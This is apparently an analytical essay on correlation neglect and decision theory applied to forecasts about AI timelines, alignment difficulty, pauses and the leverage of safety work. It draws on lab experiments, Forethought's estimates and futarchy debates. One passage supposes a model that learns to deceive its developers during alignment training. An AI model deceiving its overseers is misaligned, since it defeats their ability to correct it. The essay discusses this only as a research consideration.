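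Drawing attention to the overlap helped far more. Participants who switched between separate and overlapping reports were told to notice which kind they were seeing. Most then gave correct answers, although they had to do the same arithmetic as everyone else. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the calculation but have trouble noticing the overlap and working out what to do about it.

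The number of reports also mattered. With only two reports of two signals, the neglect disappeared, but this version was very easy because one of the reports was already the correct answer. Adding two more reports of the same signals brought some of the neglect back, even though participants could still solve the problem in the same way.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Median neglect was 0.39 in a version with slightly different rules and 0.24 in one with no time limit for reading the instructions. People with better school grades and scores on a reasoning test neglected the overlap less. A statistical model that sorted participants into two types put 17% in a type that was almost always right and 83% in a type with an average neglect of 0.79.

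In another of their experiments, which is closer to AI forecasting, participants read real newspaper reports of economic growth forecasts. One research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, so the two forecasts overlapped. The participants' estimates again suggested that they had double-counted the overlap.

### Choosing investments and schools

People also neglect links between future events, which can lead to worse choices. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) asked 146 students in Berlin to divide money between two investments. The payoff in euros depended on which of four equally likely outcomes occurred. One problem offered investments E and F, and another offered G and H.

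| Investment | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| F | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| G | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

G is the same as E, and H is the same as splitting the money equally between E and F, so the two problems offer the same choices in different forms. Someone who dislikes risk should split the money equally in the first problem and put all of it in H in the second. In the first problem, participants' choices were equivalent, on average, to putting 13% in G and the rest in H. In the second problem, they put 44% in G.

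Only one of the 146 students made equivalent choices in all four such pairs of problems, and 61% did so in none. The test is strict, because even a small random difference counts as a failure. Neglecting the correlation is one possible explanation, and a habit of splitting money equally is another. A cautious person who treated G and H as independent would put a third of the money in G, while someone who always split money equally would put in half. The students' average was between the two, at 44%, and Eyster and Weizsäcker found evidence of both habits.

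A simpler test gives clearer evidence. Thirty people chose between two fixed mixtures of a pair of investments. The first mixture paid €27.30, €18.90 or €14.40, depending on the outcome, and the second paid €15.50, €18.70 or €22.20. Participants saw only the payoffs of the separate investments, not these combined payoffs, and 29 of the 30 chose the first mixture. When the researchers showed another 39 people the combined payoffs, only 20 chose the first mixture.

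People may understand a link and still not use it. Eyster and Weizsäcker cite an earlier study in which participants correctly predicted how one investment would do given the result of another, but ignored this link when deciding where to put their money. In *Irrational Diversification*, Baltussen and Post (2011) similarly found that people tended to consider each investment's possible returns separately.

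People make the same mistake when applying to schools and universities. Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, asked 165 students to apply to two of three imaginary colleges. Admission to the best college paid $10, the middle one $5 and the worst $2.50. All three colleges used the same test, and every score from 0 to 99 was equally likely. The best college required at least 50, the middle one required at least 45 and the worst accepted everyone.

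The middle college accepts 55% of scores, but it matters only if the best college rejects the applicant, which means the applicant scored below 50. Of those scores, the middle college accepts only 45 to 49, so the chance of getting in after a rejection is 10%. Applying to the best and worst colleges earns $6.25 on average, whereas applying to the top two earns $5.25 and leaves the applicant with nothing 45% of the time. Someone who ignored the link would expect the top two to earn about $6.38 and would wrongly prefer them.

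With the shared test, 48.5% of the students applied to the top two colleges. The same students also faced a version in which each college set its own independent test and the middle one required a score of 90. Their chances were the same as before, but the 10% was now easy to see, and only 10.9% applied to the top two.

In a second experiment, the researchers set the required scores at random for 165 people online. Someone trying to earn as much as possible on average would have applied to the top two colleges 22 percentage points less often when the colleges shared a test. The participants applied to them only 3 percentage points less often.

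Rees-Jones and colleagues point to similar mistakes in real admissions. In Britain, students who apply before their exam results are known can hold one main offer and one "insurance" offer. Of these students, 42% chose an insurance offer with conditions at least as demanding as those of their main choice, which made it almost useless. Some may have misunderstood the system, so the figure doesn't measure correlation neglect alone.

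### A model of people who follow only some links

To see why the middle college is a poor second choice, an applicant has to imagine being rejected and work out what that would imply about their score. *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who find this reasoning difficult. A perfect reasoner would carry new evidence along every path in a Bayesian network, but the people in the model carry it along only some paths. They may also find it harder to draw conclusions from something they suppose than from something they have observed.

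The main example is an auction with two bidders. Each bidder privately learns a number, and the object is worth the sum of the two numbers to whoever gets it. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Winning therefore suggests that the other bidder's number is low, and a sensible bidder allows for this in advance. Many people don't, and economists call the result the "winner's curse".

Suppose each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and your rival always bids twice their number. Your own number is 40. If you ignore what winning would imply about the rival's number, you will value the object at 90, your 40 plus the rival's average of 50. But a bid of 90 wins only if the rival's number is below 45, so the object is worth 62.5 on average when you win it. You pay more than it is worth whenever the rival's number is between 40 and 45.

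In the model, a bidder might be able to reason two steps from what they know, which is their own number and bid, but no steps from what they only suppose. Such a bidder correctly works out their chance of winning, but supposing that they win teaches them nothing about the rival's bid, or therefore about the rival's number. In an open auction with a rising price, the same bidder can see the rival's bid and reaches the right answer. This fits earlier experiments, in which people bid more sensibly in open auctions.

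The invented AI example works similarly. Suppose a forecaster learns that timelines are short (S). The path from S to hard alignment (H) goes through the simple recipe (K), so it has two steps. A forecaster who can follow only one step will raise the probability of K from 0.5 to 0.8 but leave H at 0.5. One who can follow two will correctly raise both H and a weak policy response (W) to 0.68.

Even that forecaster can make a mistake when combining H and W. Ellis and Spiegler show that people who draw no conclusions from suppositions treat all the things they haven't observed as independent of each other, given what they have observed. The forecaster would therefore multiply 0.68 by 0.68 and give H and W together a probability of 0.46, when the correct figure is 0.52. Silver may have made this kind of mistake when he gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage of the nomination.

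The model explains in the same way why people fail to revise linked beliefs and why they multiply probabilities that aren't independent. But Ellis and Spiegler fitted this theory to known findings and ran no new experiment. It is also very flexible, because its user can choose which paths a person is able to follow. It does make some testable predictions. For instance, if events form a simple causal chain, anyone who draws the right conclusion about a distant event should also be right about the nearer ones. The model also implies that being able to reason a little further or having more information doesn't always make beliefs more accurate.

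### Combining a person's judgement with an AI's

Someone who asks an AI for a second opinion may not know how much of the AI's information they already have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models the benefit of the advice as the value of the AI's new information minus the harm the person does by double-counting what they and the AI both know.

An invented example shows how advice can make a person worse off. A person has two equally reliable measurements, A and B, of a quantity. An AI reports the average of the measurements it has, and the person combines this with their own average as though the two sets did not overlap. The table gives the average squared error, counting the error of a single measurement as 1.

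| The AI's measurements | Person alone | AI alone | Person who assumes no overlap | Best possible combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

An AI that only repeats A makes the person less accurate. An AI with one old measurement and one new one still helps, despite some double counting. In the last row, the AI already has everything the person knows, so the person would do best to accept its answer unchanged.

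The paper finds a similar pattern in a more general model. With little overlap, advice helps even people who ignore the overlap, until the AI becomes so good that it does better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. With a lot of overlap, it is always better to rely on the person or the AI alone than on a person advised by the AI. These results are theoretical, but the paper cites an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

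A forecaster who asks a language model about AI timelines probably shares many sources with it, since the model may have learned from the same essays and METR measurements that the forecaster has read. The model's agreement would then be weak evidence, however capable the model is.

### How far the findings apply to forecasts about AI

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or online volunteers solving short problems with known answers. People who forecast AI often know probability well and spend weeks on a question. They also discuss this kind of error openly, as Greenblatt did when he warned readers not to double-count faster progress. Neglect was less common among people with better reasoning scores, and a short hint nearly removed it, so forecasters may well do better than the participants.

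Knowing how to calculate probabilities is probably not enough. The participants who double-counted could do the arithmetic, and the investors in the earlier study could predict one return from another but didn't use the link. A forecaster can likewise know the formula for conditional probability and not notice that it applies.

The task is harder in AI forecasting than it was in the laboratory. Enke and Zimmermann told participants exactly which reports overlapped, whereas a reader of AI forecasts has to find out. There are also many more reports than the four in the experiment, and neglect increased with the number of reports. Forecasters also influence one another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes how, once a few people have made the same choice, the next person can reasonably copy it, whatever that person's own information suggests. Later observers then learn nothing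 new from the copied choice, although it looks like further evidence. If some forecasters move their dates towards the consensus for this reason, the consensus will look better supported than it is.

Feedback is unlikely to correct these mistakes. Even traders who learned the answer after every round hardly improved, and a forecaster who predicts when superintelligence will arrive gets at most one answer, perhaps decades later.

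The biggest difference between these experiments and AI forecasting is that nobody knows the true links between beliefs about AI. In the college experiment, anyone who still gave the middle college a 55% chance after a rejection was wrong. A forecaster who shortens their timelines but doesn't change their estimate of alignment difficulty may be right, for example if the news was only about funding. People who think a lot about AI may also make the opposite mistake and let a general mood shift all their beliefs together, which these experiments weren't designed to detect. The experiments are a good reason to check whether a forecaster has missed a link, but they can't show how often forecasters miss links or how large the resulting errors are.

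### What helps

Drawing people's attention to the overlap worked best in the number-guessing task. Enke and Zimmermann warn that such help is probably specific to the situation, so pointing out an overlap in one place may not teach people to look for it elsewhere. Showing people the combined payoffs also changed their choices between the two mixtures of investments. Paying people more did not help.

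Explanations helped the college applicants less. Rees-Jones and colleagues tested five kinds of help in an online experiment with 1,999 people. Most made little difference, but one based on the British admissions service's advice reduced the effect of correlation by about half. Applicants may be harder to help because they have to reason from a rejection that hasn't happened, while participants in the number-guessing task had all the evidence in front of them.

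Forecasters could try similar remedies, which the laboratory results make plausible but don't show would work in forecasting. One is to list the data source beside each forecast, so that readers can recognize three figures based on METR's tasks as one measurement. Another is to publish probabilities for scenarios, such as short timelines with hard alignment, as well as for each belief alone. This resembles showing investors the combined payoffs.

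A forecaster could also keep a list of linked beliefs and review it whenever one of them changes. Writing down in advance how much each belief should move would make the revisions less dependent on the forecaster's mood at the time. But this requires reasoning from a supposition, which is harder than reasoning from an observation in Ellis and Spiegler's model. If the model is right, forecasters should reconsider the planned revisions once the supposed event has happened.

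## Choosing a plan when its value depends on several beliefs

Some plans help only when several things are true at once. Suppose a pause in AI development is worth +10 if timelines are short and alignment is hard, because it gives researchers time they need. In every other case it is worth −2, because it delays the benefits of AI without preventing much harm. As in the invented example, short timelines (S) and hard alignment (H) each have a probability of 0.5.

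| Link between S and H | Probability of both | Expected value of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.34 | +2.08 |
| None | 0.25 | +1.00 |
| Negative | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The first figure is 10 × 0.34 − 2 × 0.66. Three people could agree on both marginal probabilities and on what a pause would achieve, and still disagree about whether to pause. The pause is worthwhile only if the probability that S and H are both true is above one in six, and forecasters disagree even about whether the link between them is positive or negative.

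For any two uncertain quantities X and Y, the general rule is:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

E means the average over all possibilities, weighted by probability. The covariance, Cov(X,Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Let X be 1 if timelines are short and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if alignment is hard and 0 otherwise. XY is then 1 only when both are true, and the covariance is 0.09, 0 or −0.09 in the three rows. The pause is worth 12XY − 2, so a positive or negative link between the beliefs raises or lowers its expected value by 12 × 0.09 = 1.08.

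Links between beliefs don't affect the expected value of a plan whose benefits add together. A plan that gains 5 if timelines are short and 3 more if alignment is hard is worth 4 on average in all three rows. But the factors that determine an AI plan's value often multiply. Safety research, for example, does good only if researchers finish in time and companies use the results.

### Probability times leverage

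People who want to reduce the risks from AI have to decide which timelines to prepare for. Forethought recommends multiplying the probability of each scenario by its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if that scenario happens.

In a comment on an essay about timelines, Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on short timelines because their leverage is higher there. If timelines are short, few people will have worked on the problem, and the work is easier to target because less will have changed. The risk is also greater, which he thinks makes most efforts more effective. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

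Forethought accepts several of these points but adds another factor, the value of a future without an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future would be good, and how good it would be may also depend on the timeline. The benefit of preventive work is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover.

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated that value for three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, and multiplied the probabilities of four conditions for getting there. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the earlier conditions hold.

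| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They avoid serious mistakes in refining and combining their values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
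| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

A single average can hide opposing trends, as in Taylor's reasoning about the first condition. She considered which country might gain a decisive advantage over all others, and how likely a few people would then be to seize control.

In the 2027 scenario, she gave the United States an 85% chance of such an advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gained one, and China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it did. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. By 2045, the US contribution falls from 19 percentage points to 2, because a slower takeoff makes coups harder, but the Chinese contribution rises from 5 points to 25.

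The 2035 value is 1.29 times the 2027 value on Taylor's figures and 1.54 times on MacAskill's. Focusing on the 2027 scenario therefore makes sense for someone who could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario, on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. A researcher who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on it.

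These thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. If a person thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds double, and the work has to reduce risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 scenario.

MacAskill rates the three scenarios far lower than Taylor does, mainly because he thinks few people may have good enough values. This barely affects how the scenarios compare, since a factor that lowers all three by the same proportion cancels out. The note gives the product of Taylor's 2045 figures as 0.14, but it is about 0.16. Correcting this reduces her threshold for preferring 2045 to 2035 from 93% to about 75%, though the 2035 scenario still has the highest value.

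Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in these numbers and describe several as guesses whose basis they can't explain. They initially expected the future to be best on long timelines, but changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much China's influence might grow. They say they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day. Both ranked 2035 highest, but their agreement adds little support because they used the same four conditions and shared arguments with each other. They want readers to conclude that the value of the future should be included in the calculation.

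The best timeline to focus on also depends on what a person can contribute. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now would pass the 29–54% test and should focus on short timelines. Funders probably would not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A later and slower takeoff might let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers that remain under human control.

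The order changes again for people who work on improving the future, for instance by making coups harder, rather than on preventing an AI takeover. Their work matters only if AI doesn't take over, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines, so it tentatively advises them to focus on scenarios around 2045. It isn't sure they could achieve more by then, because AI safety researchers have close ties to today's leading companies and may have little influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

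### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, the essay Greenblatt was answering, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues against choosing one timeline because experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

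Even people known for short timelines give a wide range of dates. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gives AI as good as top experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A plan that assumed arrival in the next term, the most likely one, would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would be worth 80% as much as if AI were certain to arrive later.

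The book has to do more good to be worth choosing if work has more leverage when AI arrives soon. Compared with a quick project that does equal good whenever AI arrives, the book has to do 25% more good in the worlds where it comes out in time, because 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If work is three times as valuable when AI arrives within five years, the quick project is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the book has to do 75% more good than the quick project does when AI arrives later. Ord agrees that the neglect of safety today can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. Still, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

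An essay on the blog Multiplier applies leverage to the choice of whether to take a master's degree in public policy. The student would study during 2027 and 2028 and then be 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If the student planned around a single date, the end of 2033, the two options would tie, because seven years of ordinary work achieve as much as five years of work that is 1.4 times as effective.

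The essay then replaces that date with a spread of periods in which people might make the most important decisions about AI. Greenblatt had endorsed rough shares for each period, but the multipliers are the essay's own.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
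| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

By taking the degree, the student gives up the whole first row in exchange for 40% more effect in the next two. Before the adjustment, this means losing 15 points and gaining 18, so the degree is worthwhile. After the adjustment, the student loses 44 points and gains about 17.

Multiplier warns that its multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But the case against the degree doesn't require a multiplier as high as 3, because the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. If the essay's weights don't account for the value of the future, dividing 3 by MacAskill's ratio of 1.54 still leaves about 1.9, which is above that threshold. The choice therefore depends much more on whether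 early work has extra leverage than on exactly how much it has.

### How pessimism changes leverage

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives reasons for and against focusing effort where the risk is highest. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may come from unusually short timelines, and anyone who wants to prevent it should focus there. But if catastrophe is very likely, short timelines may be nearly hopeless, and effort may do more good on longer ones, where success is possible.

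Two people can agree that short timelines are more dangerous and still reach opposite conclusions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project improves the odds of safety by a tenth in every scenario, so that odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety become 9.9 to 1.

| | Risk on short timelines | Reduction from the project | Risk on long timelines | Reduction from the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
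| Optimist | 10% | 0.83 points | 1% | 0.09 points |
| Pessimist | 99% | 0.10 points | 80% | 1.57 points |

The project does the most good when the chances of a good and a bad outcome are close to even. The optimist therefore expects it to do about nine times as much good on short timelines as on long ones, while the pessimist expects it to do about 16 times as much on long timelines as on short ones. Greenblatt's argument that riskier worlds give more leverage therefore holds only if a bad outcome isn't already close to certain.

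Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on short timelines are a bit stronger, and suggests planning around a date with only a 30% chance that AI arrives before it. Delaney calls this compromise between an early date and the median very simplistic. In theory, everyone should weigh their impact across all timelines. Delaney also expects people to specialise, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all make the same forecast.

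### Spreading effort across scenarios

A large group can often do better by dividing its effort among several scenarios than by choosing one, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth.

Suppose short timelines have a probability of 0.3 and a leverage of 2, and long timelines have a probability of 0.7 and a leverage of 1. Probability times leverage is 0.6 for short timelines and 0.7 for long ones. Suppose also that the good done in each scenario is proportional to the square root of the share of effort spent on that scenario, so four times the effort does twice the good.

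| Share of effort on short timelines | Expected good |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 16% (the best split if leverage were equal) | 0.88 |
| 42% (the best split) | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.92 |
| All | 0.60 |

Long timelines have the higher product, but a group that puts all its effort into planning for them achieves almost a quarter less than it could. An even split does nearly as well as the best split, so a group that spreads its effort can be quite wrong about leverage without losing much.

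Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more of it. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone further and are betting on short timelines, but nobody seems to have measured how they divide their effort. Multiplier leaves open whether the current division is far from what its own weights imply, and Delaney wants someone to study it. Without that information, Ord and Greenblatt could agree about the ideal division and still give opposite advice about what the next person should do.

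Some work is useful in several scenarios. Greenblatt expects projects aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and thinks projects aimed at long timelines usually help less if it comes soon. Keep the same probabilities and leverage, and suppose one person can do either a short-timelines project that keeps 40% of its value on long timelines or a long-timelines project that keeps 10% of its value on short ones. The short-timelines project is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 and the long-timelines project is worth 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.76. The short-timelines project is therefore better, even though probability times leverage is lower for short timelines.

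A reader of *Broad Timelines* doubted that work aimed at short timelines does so little harm if timelines turn out to be long. AI companies say that powerful AI may come soon, and use this to justify building it themselves so that they can make it safe. If timelines would otherwise have been long, that choice may have shortened them. In that case the plan changes the probabilities of the scenarios, so planners can't hold those probabilities fixed when they value it.

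Delaney adds that someone who plans for short timelines can usually change course later, because there will be time if AI is slow to arrive, but someone who prepares for long timelines and then learns that AI is a year away has few options. The exception is work that needs many years in sequence, such as building a research community, because money can't make up for a late start. Ord counts founding a field as such work. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people.

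Ord would also make long-term plans depend less on present conditions. By 2035 the leading companies and the political climate may be different, and China may lead in chips. He would therefore be less willing to compromise his values to please whoever is in power now, and would avoid claims that will look discredited if AI takes longer.

### What is worth finding out first

Before choosing a plan, a person can try to learn more. The value of a piece of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. It is zero if no possible finding would change the decision.

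With the positive link, the pause is worth +2.08 on average. Learning that timelines are long would rule it out, avoiding the loss from a useless pause. Learning that they are short would raise its value to 10 × 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 6.16. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so deciding with this information would yield 3.08 on average, which makes the information worth 3.08 − 2.08 = 1.00. Learning whether the simple recipe (K) exists would be worth only 0.76, because the value of this pause depends directly on S and H, and K predicts both imperfectly.

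Knowing the common cause is more valuable when it affects several decisions. Suppose a foundation is considering three separate projects. The first gains 1 if timelines are short, the second if alignment is hard, and the third if the policy response is weak (W). Each loses 1 otherwise.

| What the foundation learns | Gain on the S project | Gain on the H project | Gain on the W project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
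| Whether S is true | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Whether K is true | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Learning S settles one decision and slightly improves two others, while learning K improves all three. The difference in value is small here but grows with the number of projects. With six linked beliefs and six projects, learning K would be worth 1.80 and learning S only 1.40.

Oil companies face this problem when they decide where to drill, because nearby sites share geology. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (Bickel and Smith, 2006) develops a way to evaluate drilling plans when the sites depend on one another. In an example with five sites, Bickel, Smith and Meyer show that learning about the separate geological risks can also be valuable, for instance by investigating why a well failed. A well might be dry because no oil ever formed in the area, which is bad news for every site nearby,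 or because oil leaked out at that one spot, and the dry result alone doesn't show which.

If a training method fails in an alignment experiment because the model has learned to deceive its developers, other methods may be at risk too, but a programming error wouldn't put them at risk. Investigating the cause could therefore be more useful than testing the same method again.

Bhattacharjya, Eidsvik and Mukerji (2012), in *The value of information in portfolio problems with dependent projects*, study the general case, in which evidence about one project is also evidence about the others. Links between projects can justify starting a project that would lose money on average by itself. Suppose a foundation is considering two research projects, each of which costs 1 and returns 1.9 with probability 0.5, for an average loss of 0.05. If the projects are independent, the foundation should fund neither.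 But if success in the first raises the second's probability of success to 0.68, the foundation can fund the first and then fund the second only if the first succeeds, for an average gain of 0.096.

*Diversification and the Value of Exploration Portfolios* (2005) shows that this option to stop early can lead oil explorers to prefer highly correlated sites, even if they dislike risk. The advantage of correlation, which seems to contradict the usual advice to diversify, depends on being able to wait for the first result. If the foundation had to fund both projects at once, it would lose 0.10 on average with or without the link. Someone preparing for very short timelines may not have time to run projects one after another, which makes diversification more attractive.

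Two facts can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose an unnecessary pause did 30 units of harm instead of 2. Learning only that timelines were short would not justify a pause, because 10 × 0.68 − 30 × 0.32 is −2.8, and neither would learning only that alignment was hard. Learning both would be worth 3.4, because a government could then pause exactly when a pause was necessary. A research funder who judged each question alone would therefore reject both. In *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, Keisler (2005) derives conditions under which information about two independent risks is worth more together than separately.

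Links between sources of information have the opposite effect from links between decisions. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* finds that positive dependence can greatly reduce the value of extra sources. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones, and adding more forecasters can never raise that figure above two. A funder therefore has good reason to prefer a first study of some neglected common cause to another timelines forecast based on METR's data.

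### Predicting a pause and choosing one

So far we have treated the pause as something people choose. But a forecast conditional on a pause often also reflects whatever would lead governments to adopt one.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. The risk of catastrophe is 50% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy. A pause cuts the risk by a fifth in both cases, to 40% and 4%. Governments have an 80% chance of pausing if alignment is hard, because AI then misbehaves in alarming ways, and a 20% chance if it is easy.

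| | Risk if alignment is hard | Risk if alignment is easy | Risk in the worlds where governments choose this | Risk if someone imposed it in every world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 40% | 4% | 33% | 22% |
| No pause | 50% | 5% | 14% | 27.5% |

A good forecaster would correctly forecast a risk of 33% with a pause and 14% without one. Four-fifths of the worlds with a pause have hard alignment, so the average risk there is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 4%, or about 33%. But a government would be mistaken to avoid a pause because of these forecasts, since imposing one lowers the risk from 27.5% to 22%.

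The 33% and 14% are ordinary conditional probabilities, P(A|B). Statisticians write the chance of A if someone makes B happen, regardless of the circumstances, as P(A|do(B)). Hard alignment makes both a pause and a catastrophe more likely, but bringing about a pause doesn't make alignment harder.

This distinction matters for futarchy, Hanson's proposal to make decisions with conditional prediction markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines traders betting on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Traders may think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but they have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board wants to ruin Musk. If she fired him, they would conclude that the rumour was probably true and that she might go on to damage the company. So the market would predict a lower share price after a firing, even though the firing itself would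 raise it.

The 2015 LessWrong post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a purer example. Seven states of the world are equally likely, and in two of them North Korea attacks the United States whoever wins the presidential election. Hillary Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, and Jeb Bush wins in the other four, one of which has an attack. A market would put the risk at one in three under Clinton and one in four under Bush. Voters who chose Bush for that reason would not reduce the risk, which is two in seven whichever candidate they choose.

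### Estimating the effect of the policy

One remedy is to hold the common cause fixed. In the pause example, forecasters estimate the risk with a pause separately for hard and easy alignment, then average the two using the probability of each before anyone knows whether there will be a pause:

P(catastrophe|do(pause)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.22

The same calculation without a pause gives 0.275. This method works if alignment difficulty is the only common cause of a pause and a catastrophe. If a crisis between great powers also frightens governments into pausing and makes catastrophe more likely, forecasters have to hold the presence of a crisis fixed too.

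The number of forecasts soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no common causes have 1,024 combinations, so comparing a pause with no pause would take 2,048 conditional forecasts. One commenter on the 2015 post said that fewer estimates are enough if most of the causes aren't directly connected. The post also notes that people may disagree about what the common causes are, or change their minds after trading has begun. Forecasters also must not hold fixed anything that the pause is meant to change. If they compared worlds with equal amounts of finished alignment research, they would miss the main benefit of more time.

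Dynomight shows that it doesn't necessarily work to let the forecasts themselves determine the decision so that nothing else can influence both the decision and the outcome. In the example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin, and the organisers toss the one with the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

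Traders have a reason to pay more for coin B, even though coin A should be the favourite, because somebody may discover before trading ends whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will toss it, and everyone who bought early will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and those buyers will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran a version of this experiment in which traders learned the truth about B a day before the market closed. Before they learned it, they bid B far above A.

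Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices can mislead, but he attributes the problem to decisions based on information that appears after traders set the prices. In Bailey's version, the prices were right by the time the market closed. Hanson proposes that decision-makers announce the timing of a decision just before they make it, and that people with inside information be allowed to trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market could compare the first policy, the second policy, and waiting at each step.

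These conditions fit a company board's decision better than a forecast about AI. Most forecasts of AI risk are made years before any government would decide on a pause, and the most likely reason for a pause is alarming news in the meantime. Officials may also have secret evidence that they can't let anyone trade on. Hanson's advice is most useful close to the decision, when forecasters know roughly what the government knows.

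Random decisions also solve the problem. If a coin toss determined whether there was a pause, half of the worlds with a pause would have hard alignment, and the forecasts would be 22% and 27.5%. Companies can test some safety measures this way, by applying them to randomly chosen projects. A government is unlikely to decide on a worldwide pause at random, but forecasters can imagine that one did. Asking for the risk "if a coin toss led to a pause" makes clear that the pause is not evidence of anything else. The answer still depends on the forecaster's judgement, and there would be no data from real random decisions to correct it.

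Dynomight thinks ordinary conditional forecasts are still useful if people treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence. In the pause example, an insurer can use the 33% figure to judge how worried to be after a pause begins, but it doesn't settle whether a government should begin one.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of catastrophe can lead governments to act. Suppose they will pause if the published risk is above 25% and not otherwise, and that the risk is 22% with a pause and 27.5% without one. Then any single number forecasters publish will be wrong, because a number above 25% causes a pause that lowers the risk to 22%, while a number of 25% or less leaves the risk at 27.5%.

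Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict, which they call performative. Such a forecast is correct if it matches the probabilities that result from publishing it, and sometimes no correct forecast exists. In their example, a forecast of many Covid cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases.

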